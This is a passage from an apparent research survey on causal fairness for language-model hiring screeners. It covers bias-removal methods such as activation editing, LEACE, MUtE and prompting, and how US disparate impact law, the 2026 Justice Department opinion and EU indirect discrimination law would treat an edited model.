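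Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, build a similar comparison into the training of a language model. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labeled each pair by whether the difference should matter to a correct answer. Where it should not, training penalizes the model if its answers to the two prompts differ in average quality, as scored by a separate reward model. That reward model was itself biased, since it gave the same answer more credit when the prompt described a white or male person. Demir and colleagues therefore score both sets of answers under the same prompt. If x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the answers to them, r is the reward and τ swaps the demographic words in an answer, the penalty is

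½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality. They cite counterfactual fairness as their model, but they test for a direct effect, because only the demographic words differ within a pair. The penalty also compares only average quality, and two equally good answers can recommend different things.

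### Adjusting the facts instead of the network

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, control the facts a language model writes about without changing the network. In their main example, an analyst wants fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a sex and an age, and the model supplies an education, a job and a salary. For each of these, the analyst chooses whether to remove the direct, indirect or spurious effect of sex. The analyst can also list variables, such as education, that count as a business necessity, and any path through a listed variable is exempt.

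The method first fits a statistical model to survey data on the relevant population. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one. It then adjusts the data to remove the chosen effects, draws one record from the adjusted data, and instructs the language model to write a story containing exactly those values.

The adjustment preserves each person's rank within their group, which is the same untestable assumption as giving each candidate in the hiring example a single U. If every variable is recomputed in this way for one fixed value of the attribute, x₀, then

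P_adjusted(y | x, z) = P(y | x₀, z)

Here y is the generated record, x is the stated attribute, and z is the background facts, such as age. The right side does not contain x, so records for people with the same background have the same distribution, whatever race or sex is stated.

Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on three American surveys and one synthetic population. On average across the final outcomes, such as salary and diabetes, removing only the direct effect reduced it from 6.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Removing all three effects reduced the overall gap from 6.6 to 0.5 points and left each effect below half a point, so the small gap did not come from large effects canceling out. In the synthetic population, exempting education reduced the salary gap from 9.3 to 4.2 points. Some gap should remain in that case, but the measurements do not separate permitted effects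 from forbidden ones that the method failed to remove.

The stories matched the values supplied for them at least 98.7 percent of the time, so the fairness comes from the adjusted data, which the language model copies faithfully. This limits what the results imply for hiring, where the model reads a record that already exists. Okanović and colleagues note that when a user supplies facts that the attribute has already influenced, removing its influence completely means overwriting those facts. In hiring, the model would then score an applicant on a work history she did not have.

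### One function for erasure and counterfactuals

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, derives both an erased and a counterfactual version of a representation from the same function. For each group i, the method fits a reversible function fᵢ that turns the group's distribution of activations into one common distribution. Applying a person's own function erases the attribute, because every group then looks alike. Applying another group's function in reverse gives the counterfactual:

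erased version = fᵢ(h)

counterfactual version = fⱼ⁻¹(fᵢ(h))

In the version of the hiring example where qualifications are more spread out among white candidates, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5. The function leaves Q unchanged for Black candidates and converts it to (Q − 0.5)/1.5 for white candidates. A Black candidate with a qualification of 0.8 keeps 0.8 as her erased value. Her white counterpart has a qualification of 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.7, which the function also converts to 0.8. Unlike LEACE, the function removes the difference in spread as well as the difference in averages.

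With many neurons, infinitely many functions make the groups look alike, and they pair people differently. Saillenfest chooses one that mostly shifts activations along the difference between the groups' averages, because language models often store concepts as directions. This geometric preference replaces a causal graph, but it gives no reason to believe that the paired representation is the one a person would have had in the other group. Silva's objection to treating demographic parity as counterfactual fairness therefore also applies.

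The experiments measure group differences. On professional biographies, erasing gender reduced the typical gap between women and men in correctly identified professions from 0.164 to 0.091, while accuracy fell from 80.0 to 70.2 percent. An earlier eraser, KRaM, reduced the gap to 0.056 but lowered accuracy to 51.2 percent. On tweets labeled by race, KRaM was slightly better on both measures. Saillenfest also trained a classifier on 50,000 original representations and their 50,000 counterfactuals. This reduced the gap in the biographies from 0.171 to 0.105, while accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.1 percent, and the trained classifier works on unedited representations.

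MUtE needs group labels for fitting but predicts the group of each new person. When the prediction is wrong, the counterfactual moves in roughly the opposite of the correct direction. The method also handles only one attribute at a time, and Saillenfest warns that erasing that attribute may encourage a model to rely on proxies.

### Prompts based on a causal graph

Employers who use a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed prompts for this situation in *Prompting Fairness*, basing them on an assumed graph of how a language model reaches a decision. In this graph, gender can influence the decision through a representation of the neutral facts or through a representation of the text that mentions gender. One prompting strategy steers the model toward the neutral facts, another counteracts stereotypes about who does which job, and a third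 tells the model not to use gender.

Li and colleagues state a theorem that the decision is independent of gender if the three strategies fully achieve their aims. Their proof shows only that each of the two representations is independent of gender. The theorem needs the pair to be jointly independent of gender, because two representations can each carry no information about gender and still carry it in combination. A larger problem is that no prompt guarantees any of these conditions, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge.

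The model answers each question twice, first with the gendered words replaced by neutral ones, then with the original wording and its first answer included. In the test sentences, the model must work out which of two workers "she" or "he" refers to. The table gives percent accuracy on the harder sentences.

| Model | Stereotypical pronoun, before | Other pronoun, before | Stereotypical pronoun, after | Other pronoun, after |
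| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 | 63.0 | 84.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 82.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

GPT-4 improved on the sentences it had been getting wrong, while Claude 2's gap closed mostly because it got worse on the stereotypical ones. On yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, adding the neutral answer to anti-bias instructions reduced the gaps further, but no combination eliminated them. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Karvonen and Marks later found that anti-bias instructions can fail when a prompt includes realistic details.

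These tests change only the demographic words, so they again concern a direct effect. An employer screening résumés who already had a decision made without the candidate's name could use that decision and skip the second question. Neither version would address an alumni network or a club that the neutral text still mentions.

### What each method needs compared with ablation

| Method | Are admissible paths kept? | Is a causal graph assumed? | Must each person's attribute be known? |
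| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ablation | Only those through features left in place | No | To find the feature, not to apply the edit |
| Steering, Anderson and colleagues | No way to exempt them | Only to filter altered records | To build the pairs |
| Causally fair generation, Okanović and colleagues | Yes, through listed variables | Yes, of the population | Yes, in the survey and in each adjusted record |
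| MUtE, Saillenfest | No way to exempt them | No | For fitting, then predicted |
| Two-step prompting, Li and colleagues | Facts in the neutral question remain, whether admissible or not | Yes, of the model's reasoning | No, but someone must find the words that reveal it |

Only the method of Okanović and colleagues lets a user state which paths are admissible, and it also needs the most information. With ablation, whoever chooses the features to delete makes that judgment. In the hiring example, deleting the name and club features achieved path-specific fairness because the screener stored qualification and club involvement separately, though a résumé often combines the two in one sentence.

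### When one passage carries both qualification and proxy

Suppose a candidate writes that she founded a mentoring program for Black engineers and managed its budget. Managing a budget is relevant to the job, and the rest of the sentence signals her race. A path-specific test would have to give this sentence two different values at once, taking the evidence of skill from what she actually wrote and the racial signal from what she would have written had she been white.

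A variable in this position is called a "recanting witness" because it has to give one statement for one path and a contradictory one for the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the term, which comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, and reports their proof that, in a graph without hidden variables, data can determine a path-specific effect only if the effect has no recanting witness. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) applies the same condition to fair prediction.

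Suppose half of the Black candidates' actual sentences show management skill, and half of the sentences they would have written as white candidates signal that they are white. If the screener gives one point only when both are present, the average score in the test is the share of candidates for whom both are true. That share could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and nobody can observe both sentences from the same person to find out. If the screener instead added separate points for skill and for the racial signal, the two averages would be enough to calculate the average score. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) likewise concludes that such effects generally require stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

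Okanović and colleagues face this problem even with survey variables. If the analyst exempts employment but not education, education affects salary along an exempt path through employment and a forbidden path that bypasses it. To avoid this, they require the list of exempt variables to include any variable that the attribute affects and that causes a listed variable. Otherwise, they assume that people keep their ranks. No equivalent rule exists for a sentence in a résumé screener's input, because exempting the whole sentence would also exempt its racial signal.

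Engineers have one advantage over statisticians because they can combine a model's activations from two sentences. If they had both the original sentence and a version with the candidate's race changed, they could run the model on each, keep the activations for skill from the first, and insert the activations for race from the second. This swap is routine inside a network, although no written sentence could contain the same combination. The method would still require a believable alternative sentence for each candidate, a judgment about which parts count as skill, and repeated edits so that later layers did not recover race from the original words. The model would also have to store skill and race separately.

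Experiments that turn edited representations back into text suggest that models often do not separate gender from other traits, such as occupation. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, changed the gender in representations of biographies and used a second model to write out the result. A male lawyer in Florida became "Ms. Wax", whose practice now included family law. After a stronger edit, she worked entirely in family law, with child custody among her specialties. Changing women to men made the word "developer" more common. Erasing gender with LEACE did not produce neutral text. Annotators read 66 percent of the women's biographies as describing men after the erasure, up from 11 percent before.

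Some of these changes come from the imperfect conversion back to text, but Saillenfest's results suggest that the edit causes much of the rest. The outputs were scored on word overlap with biographies in which only the gendered words had changed, where 100 is a perfect match. The conversion alone scored 78.7, and MUtE's counterfactuals scored 32.9. When Avitan and colleagues changed male doctors to female, the new biographies often replaced "Dr." with "Ms.", so the edit removed a qualification as well as changing the gender.

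## Disparate impact law applied to an edited model

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination in the United States, covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. An employer can therefore be liable for a practice that is neutral on its face, even if nobody meant to discriminate. An employer that uses a screener with its race feature deleted could easily face such a claim, because the screener may still reject far more Black candidates than white ones even though it no longer responds to a candidate's name.

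A disparate impact case depends on whether the employer's practice caused a disparity between groups. A court compares the groups' results under the practice with what they would have been without it. In causal terms, the intervention is on the practice, and race is used only to sort applicants into groups. The plaintiff therefore doesn't need a theory of what it means to change someone's race, which was the most disputed part of the causal criteria.

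### Griggs, Wards Cove and the 1991 Act

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded more Black workers than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse the requirements.

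In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most production-line workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite, and most of its other workers were white. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this contrast alone did not prove disparate impact and that plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice responsible. It also held that an employer had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, leaving the plaintiff to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the ruling on the employer's burden but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

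A case now has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have caused less disparity.

The Justice Department now reads all three steps narrowly. On June 9, 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, sent an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. It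 says disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

The opinion corrects the EEOC's approach in three ways. Plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality" requirement by showing that the practice itself produced the disparity. Employers need to show only that the practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Any alternative a plaintiff proposes must serve that purpose equally well.

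### Selection rates in the hiring example

Plaintiffs usually start with selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Suppose the employer in the hiring example interviews everyone who scores above 1.0, and engineers set each feature they remove to 0.

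| Features removed | Black candidates selected | White candidates selected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.7% | 67.9% | 0.26 |
| Name | 17.7% | 46.3% | 0.38 |
| Name and club | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.51 |

All three versions fail the rule. The model without the name and club features satisfies path-specific fairness if qualification is an admissible path, yet it selects Black candidates at about half the rate of white ones. Its owner would still need a business justification. With LEACE, the model would select 40.8 percent of each group.

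The ratio can rise without anyone gaining an interview. Deleting the name feature raises it from 0.26 to 0.38, but no additional Black candidate gets an interview, because the feature was already 0 for all of them. Deleting the club feature as well takes interviews away from some Black candidates. An employer with a fixed number of interviews to fill would lower the cutoff. If it interviewed 42.8 percent of all applicants, as the unedited screener does, the model with both features deleted would select 33.1 percent of Black candidates and 52.5 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.63.

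The engineers' choice of constant matters for the same reason. If they set the name feature to 1 for everyone instead of 0, the selection rates are 35.5 and 67.9 percent, a ratio of 0.52, though race has the same effect on the score with either constant. With both features removed, the employer could pass the four-fifths rule by moving the cutoff to −0.4, where the rates are 65.5 and 81.6 percent, but it would then interview almost three quarters of its applicants.

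Sample size also matters, because courts often look for a difference of at least about two standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce. If 50 Black and 50 white candidates applied and the model without either feature selected 8 Black and 15 white candidates, the difference would be about 1.7 standard deviations. With 500 in each group and 79 and 154 selected, it would be about 5.6. A vendor that runs one model for many employers will produce samples large enough to reveal even small disparities, but a plaintiff would have to show that combining the employers' data makes sense.

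The experiments on edited models did not measure selection rates of this kind. Karvonen and Marks gave every group the same résumés, so differences in qualifications could not affect their results. A gap of 2.5 points satisfies the four-fifths rule whenever the favored group's selection rate is at least 12.5 percent. But the edited models would pass with real applicants only if their résumés were similar across groups, which is in doubt in a disparate impact case.

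### Which practice caused the disparity

The practice a plaintiff challenges could be the whole screener, the cutoff, or an element of the model, such as the weight it gives to the club. The 1991 Act allows a court to treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This provision might cover some neural networks, but engineers who can switch off the club feature and recount the selections have separated one element from the rest, and an employer could argue that the plaintiff must do the same.

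A rejected candidate cannot run that test without a court order for access to the activations, which belong to the employer or its vendor. The Office of Legal Counsel would also require the initial complaint to include facts that point to causation, before the plaintiff has seen any of the company's records. A plaintiff could still compare selection rates before and after an employer adopted a screener, or submit test applications.

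Separating the elements can also work against an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates failed a promotion exam at a higher rate, and the employer balanced the final numbers by promoting enough of the Black candidates who passed. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the exam. LEACE similarly balances the final numbers but leaves the points for club membership in place. The comparison is imperfect, because the exam eliminated people outright, while points for a club only contribute to a total. A court would probably look at the score as a whole, but equal selection rates are not a guaranteed defense under *Teal*.

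The "robust causality" requirement raises a harder problem for the model that uses only qualification. Its disparity depends on race having affected who could become qualified before anyone applied. The Office of Legal Counsel says the practice, not "external factors", must have caused the disparity. If unequal schooling is such a factor, the employer would be liable only for the effects of race that pass through the name and the club, and the legal test would come close to path-specific fairness. The opinion leans toward this reading when it criticizes the EEOC for encouraging employers to consider the effects of discrimination by other people and institutions.

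This reading is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*. The education requirement excluded Black workers largely because segregated schools had served them badly. The company had not created those schools, but it was still responsible for the requirement. On the more natural reading, a practice causes a disparity if selection rates would be closer without it. The "robust causality" requirement would then block claims based only on the makeup of a workforce, as in *Wards Cove*, but the qualification-only screener could still be challenged.

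On that reading, an employer may also have to justify a disparity that race did not cause. In the version of the example where a family's region widens the qualification gap to 0.8, the model without the name and club features would select 42.1 percent of white candidates, if the spread within each group stayed the same. The ratio of selection rates would fall from 0.51 to 0.38. Race causes none of the additional disparity, so a causal criterion would exclude it, but the selection rates include it.

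### Job-relatedness and the admissible path

Once the plaintiff has linked a disparity to the screener, the employer must defend the screener as job related. The usual method is validation, which means collecting evidence that a selection procedure measures something relevant to the job. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing that its scores predict performance, that it resembles the work, or that it measures a trait that matters for the work. For a language model that scores résumés, the most direct approach is to compare the scores with how well people later perform.

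Job-relatedness resembles the admissible path in path-specific fairness because both can excuse a disparity that arises through qualifications. But an analyst makes a path admissible by judging it legitimate, while an employer has to produce evidence of job-relatedness. The hiring example has no performance data, so it cannot establish that Q is job related.

Suppose that performance equals qualification plus luck, where luck has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of everything else. The correlation between each version's scores and performance measures how well that version predicts performance. In the last column, the share of candidates interviewed is fixed at 42.8 percent.

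| Screener | Correlation with performance | Ratio of selection rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Name feature removed | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Name and club features removed | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The unedited screener predicts performance fairly well, although it gives 0.6 points for a white-sounding name. An employer could present a correlation of 0.63 as evidence that its screener is job related, because the legitimate part of the score carries the irrelevant parts along with it. Validation assesses the practice as a whole, while path-specific fairness examines each route. A model can therefore pass the legal test and fail the causal one. (A plaintiff could attack the points for names separately, as disparate treatment.)

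The reverse can also happen. If qualification in the example measured general education, an analyst might accept the path through it as legitimate, but an employer would lose, roughly as Duke Power did, if it could not show that this education helps people do the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel would remove most of this burden. It treats aptitude tests, SAT scores, high school graduation requirements and background checks as presumptively job related, and reserves liability for practices with no plausible link to the job. Under that standard, the employer might be able to keep the club feature by saying that membership suggests an ability to work with others, without having to prove it. The opinion is more permissive than path-specific fairness, under which the route through the club is unfair unless someone defends it as legitimate.

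The statute's wording makes this the most vulnerable part of the opinion. The employer must "demonstrate" business necessity, and Title VII defines that verb as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. Congress chose that wording in 1991, after *Wards Cove* had relieved employers of the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favor would return much of that burden to the plaintiff. The opinion's support comes mainly from later decisions under other laws, especially a 2015 housing case that requires courts to give defendants room to explain their policies.

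### Ablation as a less discriminatory alternative

Path-specific fairness permits any disparity along an admissible path, so it has no counterpart to the third step of disparate impact analysis. At that step, an employer that has proved its screener is job related can still lose under Title VII because another method would have served it as well with less disparity. If an ablation is available, it is a natural candidate for that other method.

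In the example with a performance measure, the plaintiff has a strong argument against the unedited screener. Removing the name and club features raises the correlation with performance from 0.63 to 0.72 and the ratio of selection rates from 0.26 to 0.63. The edited screener should satisfy even the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, since it predicts better and causes less disparity, provided it costs little to run. The plaintiff's argument is weaker once the employer has made that edit. LEACE would eliminate the remaining disparity, but it would lower the correlation to 0.65. It also adjusts scores for race, which raises the separate issue of race-conscious remedies that the Supreme Court addressed in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

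Legal authorities disagree about how close an alternative must come to the original. The U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the test in *Ricci* requires an available practice that has less disparate impact and "serves the employer's legitimate needs". The Office of Legal Counsel requires the alternative to be equally effective, counting cost and other burdens, and adds that a plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. It cites *Wards Cove* for this. But *The Roots of Disparate Impact* notes that under the 1991 Act, courts must judge alternatives by the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*. The passage cited by the Office quotes an earlier decision, from 1988, which partly answers this objection. But only four justices joined that part of the 1988 decision, so it was not a binding majority ruling.

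The debatable-cost rule would matter a great deal for real models. Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered every model's accuracy on a general exam. Nobody knows whether that loss makes a model worse at choosing IT workers, and neither they nor Nguyen and Tan compared the edited models' choices with later job performance. An employer could therefore call the edit's effectiveness debatable. A plaintiff could reply that the employer never showed that the unedited model predicted performance either. That reply should be strong in an ordinary Title VII case, where the employer must first prove job-relatedness, but it would be much weaker if courts presumed job-relatedness.

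Performance data can also be misleading. Suppose managers rate white employees one point higher than Black employees for the same work. In the example, the unedited screener's correlation with the ratings would be 0.74, against 0.72 for the version without the name and club features. The biased screener would look slightly more effective because its bias matches the managers' bias. A plaintiff who accepted the ratings as the measure of effectiveness would lose the argument that the edited version is at least as effective, which should have been easy to win.

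An ablation can also increase the disparity. Many recent models favor Black names, so suppose the screener subtracted 0.6 points for a white name instead of adding them. At a cutoff of 1.0, it would select 17.7 percent of Black candidates and 25.8 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.69. Deleting the name feature would raise the white selection rate to 46.3 percent and lower the ratio to 0.38. The edit would remove the direct effect of race, but a Black plaintiff could not use it as a less discriminatory alternative, because the bias had been offsetting part of the disparity from other sources.

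White candidates might have their own claim over such a model if it selected them at a lower rate. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects the argument, made by some scholars, that disparate impact protects only historically disadvantaged groups. It cites a 2025 Supreme Court decision that gave majority and minority plaintiffs the same protection in disparate treatment cases. That decision did not address disparate impact, but its reasoning probably extends to it.

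Finally, the edit has to be available to the employer. A company that rents a closed commercial model cannot edit it, so the relevant alternative might be to switch vendors, use an edited open model, or ask the vendor to make the change. The statute's wording, that the employer "refuses" an alternative, also suggests that someone must have proposed it or that the employer knew about it.

Vendors are more likely than employers to know whether a less discriminatory version of a model exists, because they compare many versions before releasing one. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance on selection tools that use artificial intelligence, warned that failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm considered during development could lead to liability. The agency removed the document from its website in early 2025, but the argument rests on the statute. An engineer's record of an ablation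 that reduced the disparity without measurably worsening the model's performance would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. This creates an unfortunate incentive to avoid running such tests or recording the results.

### The force of the opinion and the status of the guidelines

The June opinion sets out the executive branch's position. It affects what the EEOC and the Justice Department will enforce, but it does not change Title VII, and courts need not follow it. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a client briefing from the American law firm Husch Blackwell, advises employers not to restructure their hiring around the opinion. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws.

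A group of former EEOC officials pointed out in a July 1 rebuttal that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about drawing congressional districts. They called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring and warned that the opinion would encourage employers to use screening tools without testing whether they are relevant to the job.

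The former officials have the stronger argument about present law, because the text of the 1991 Act assigns the burdens and no Supreme Court decision has overturned it. It is harder to predict what the Court will do. In *Callais*, the Court reinterpreted a provision of the Voting Rights Act that had also covered unequal results, limiting it to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel proposes narrowing Title VII in the same way, and the Court could agree.

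The EEOC is also moving to rescind the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December 2026, so the guidelines seem to remain in force. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, would end the requirement to keep records for analyzing selection by race, sex and ethnicity.

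The EEOC says in its plan that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret them. But OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

Rescinding the guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule as an EEOC benchmark, but the rule was never part of the statute, and plaintiffs could still use selection rates and significance tests. Employers would lose an accepted method for proving that a test was job related. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will still find the guidelines' validation principles persuasive. The safest course for an employer with an edited model is to keep the same kinds of evidence as before, including selection rates from before and after the edit and any data on how the selected candidates performed.

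### Mobley v. Workday and state rules

The best-known private suit is against Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 the court accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, so a plaintiff may not have to sue each employer separately.

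In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling means that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Workday denies them, and no court has decided whether its software caused a disparity.

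Deleting a race feature would answer only part of such a suit. After an edit fitted to race, the model can still respond to a graduation date or a gap in employment, which can reveal age or disability. The June opinion is also of limited use to a defendant here, because it interprets Title VII, and age and disability claims arise under other statutes. It also expressly does not address disparate impact in age discrimination.

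Plaintiffs can also sue under state law. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the case, a claim the judge called "odd" at a hearing, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The ban on postcodes closely resembles Kilbertus and colleagues' proxy criterion, because the legislature has named the proxy in advance.

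New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median and divides it by the highest group's share. In the hiring example, this ratio is 0.32 for the unedited screener, 0.51 with the name feature removed and 0.67 with the club feature removed too. The city requires employers to publish the results but sets no passing mark. Because the measure ignores the employer's own cutoff, the audited ratio of 0.67 for the model with both features removed is higher than the 0.51 its applicants would face at a cutoff of 1.0.

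### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A similar definition applies to sex. EU law has no four-fifths rule. Because the directive's definition uses the words "would put", a claimant may be able to succeed without statistics from the employer's own applicants.

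In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district and much lower elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, accepted that this could be a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less harmful measures could achieve it. The district was a proxy for ethnicity, and the shopkeeper who brought the case was not Roma. By analogy, a white candidate rejected for not belonging to a mostly white club might also be able to challenge the screener.

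The main difference from American law is who has the burden of proof on alternatives. Once a claimant establishes facts suggesting discrimination, the employer must prove that its practice was necessary, including that no less harmful method would have worked. An employer would have to explain why it kept the club feature instead of deleting it. Under the June opinion, an American plaintiff would have to find the ablation and prove that it reduces the disparity and works equally well.

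European claimants also struggle to get evidence from companies. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired or on what basis. It added that a refusal to disclose anything could count toward a presumption of discrimination. A company that declined to test its screener with the race feature removed, or to share the results, might therefore strengthen the case against it.

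## Whether the edit is itself unlawful different treatment

An edit that narrows a racial disparity can lead to a lawsuit. Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, and a white candidate who loses an interview because of the edit might argue that the employer took it away because of race. The claim has some basis, because engineers usually need racial labels to find the feature, they often act because they have seen a racial disparity, and some edits add or subtract points according to the race that a résumé suggests.

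Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire anyone because of race or sex, and a plaintiff can win by showing that race was "a motivating factor" even if other factors also mattered. Business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination. Under section 2000e-2(l), employers also may not adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

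Congress added that provision in 1991 to end a practice called race norming. Government employment offices had been reporting scores on a general aptitude test as percentiles within each candidate's racial group. The Labor and Justice departments had disagreed about whether this was legal and fair, according to *Issues in Equity and Law*.

No court appears to have ruled on how these provisions apply to editing a model's activations. It is also unsettled whether a language model's score for a résumé counts as a "test". If it doesn't, the general ban on disparate treatment still applies.

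### Ricci v. DeStefano

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on the conflict between the two prohibitions. New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams for promotion to fire captain and lieutenant. On the captain exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent each of Black and Hispanic candidates. The rankings left no Black candidate eligible for any open position. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued.

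The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. However good its aims, the city had rejected the test results because the higher scorers were white. An employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates is not enough, even one large enough to violate the four-fifths rule. The employer also needs strong evidence that the test was not job related, or that an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact was available.

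New Haven's proposed alternatives resembled edits to a model. The city had weighted the written exam at 60 percent and the oral exam at 40 percent. Changing the weights to 30 and 70 percent would have let it consider three Black candidates. The Court found no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary or that the new ones were equally valid, and said that changing them could well have violated the ban on score adjustment. The city also suggested banding, or rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties. The Court said that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have violated the ban.

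However, the Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Whether an edit is lawful may therefore depend on when engineers make it as well as on what it does.

### Labels used only in development

Fitting a race direction does not involve a decision about any applicant. Karvonen and Marks took their labels from synthetic texts, so they did not need to know any real person's race. If engineers find a direction this way and delete it before anyone applies, their work looks like the design-stage work the Court described.

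But using the labels only during development does not make the finished model lawful. LEACE also needs labels only for fitting, yet it then adjusts scores according to the race it infers from each résumé.

Timing is harder to judge for software than for an exam, because a screener may run all year, so any edit comes after some applicants and before others. Suppose the employer in the hiring example scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 white candidates, and 177 of the Black candidates and 679 of the white candidates pass. If it then deletes the name feature and rescores everyone, 216 white candidates lose interviews. Like the New Haven firefighters, they would lose a result they already had. If the edit applied only to later applicants, nobody would. A federal appeals court distinguished *Ricci* on similar grounds in 2013, in the case of a white police officer in Buffalo who missed a likely promotion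 when the city switched to a new exam.

The firefighters had also studied for months, and the Court gave weight to their expectations. Most applicants have not prepared for a résumé screener and may not know it exists, so this part of the reasoning would help them less.

### A feature held constant for everyone

Deleting the name feature gives two candidates with the same record the same score, whatever their names suggest. It resembles an orchestra's blind audition, in which musicians play behind a screen. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that blind auditions are job related. Engineers may use racial labels to choose the constant that replaces the feature's value, as Karvonen and Marks did with their midpoint, but every candidate receives the same constant.

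A plaintiff could still point out that setting the feature to 0 lowers every white candidate's score by 0.6 points and leaves Black candidates' scores unchanged. But the old scores already depended on race, and it would be strange to read a ban on race-based scoring as protection for a race-based bonus. Even if a court treated the deletion as race-based action, the employer could probably satisfy *Ricci*. Points for a name have nothing to do with the job, and in the version of the example with a performance measure, deleting them narrows the disparity and improves the predictions.

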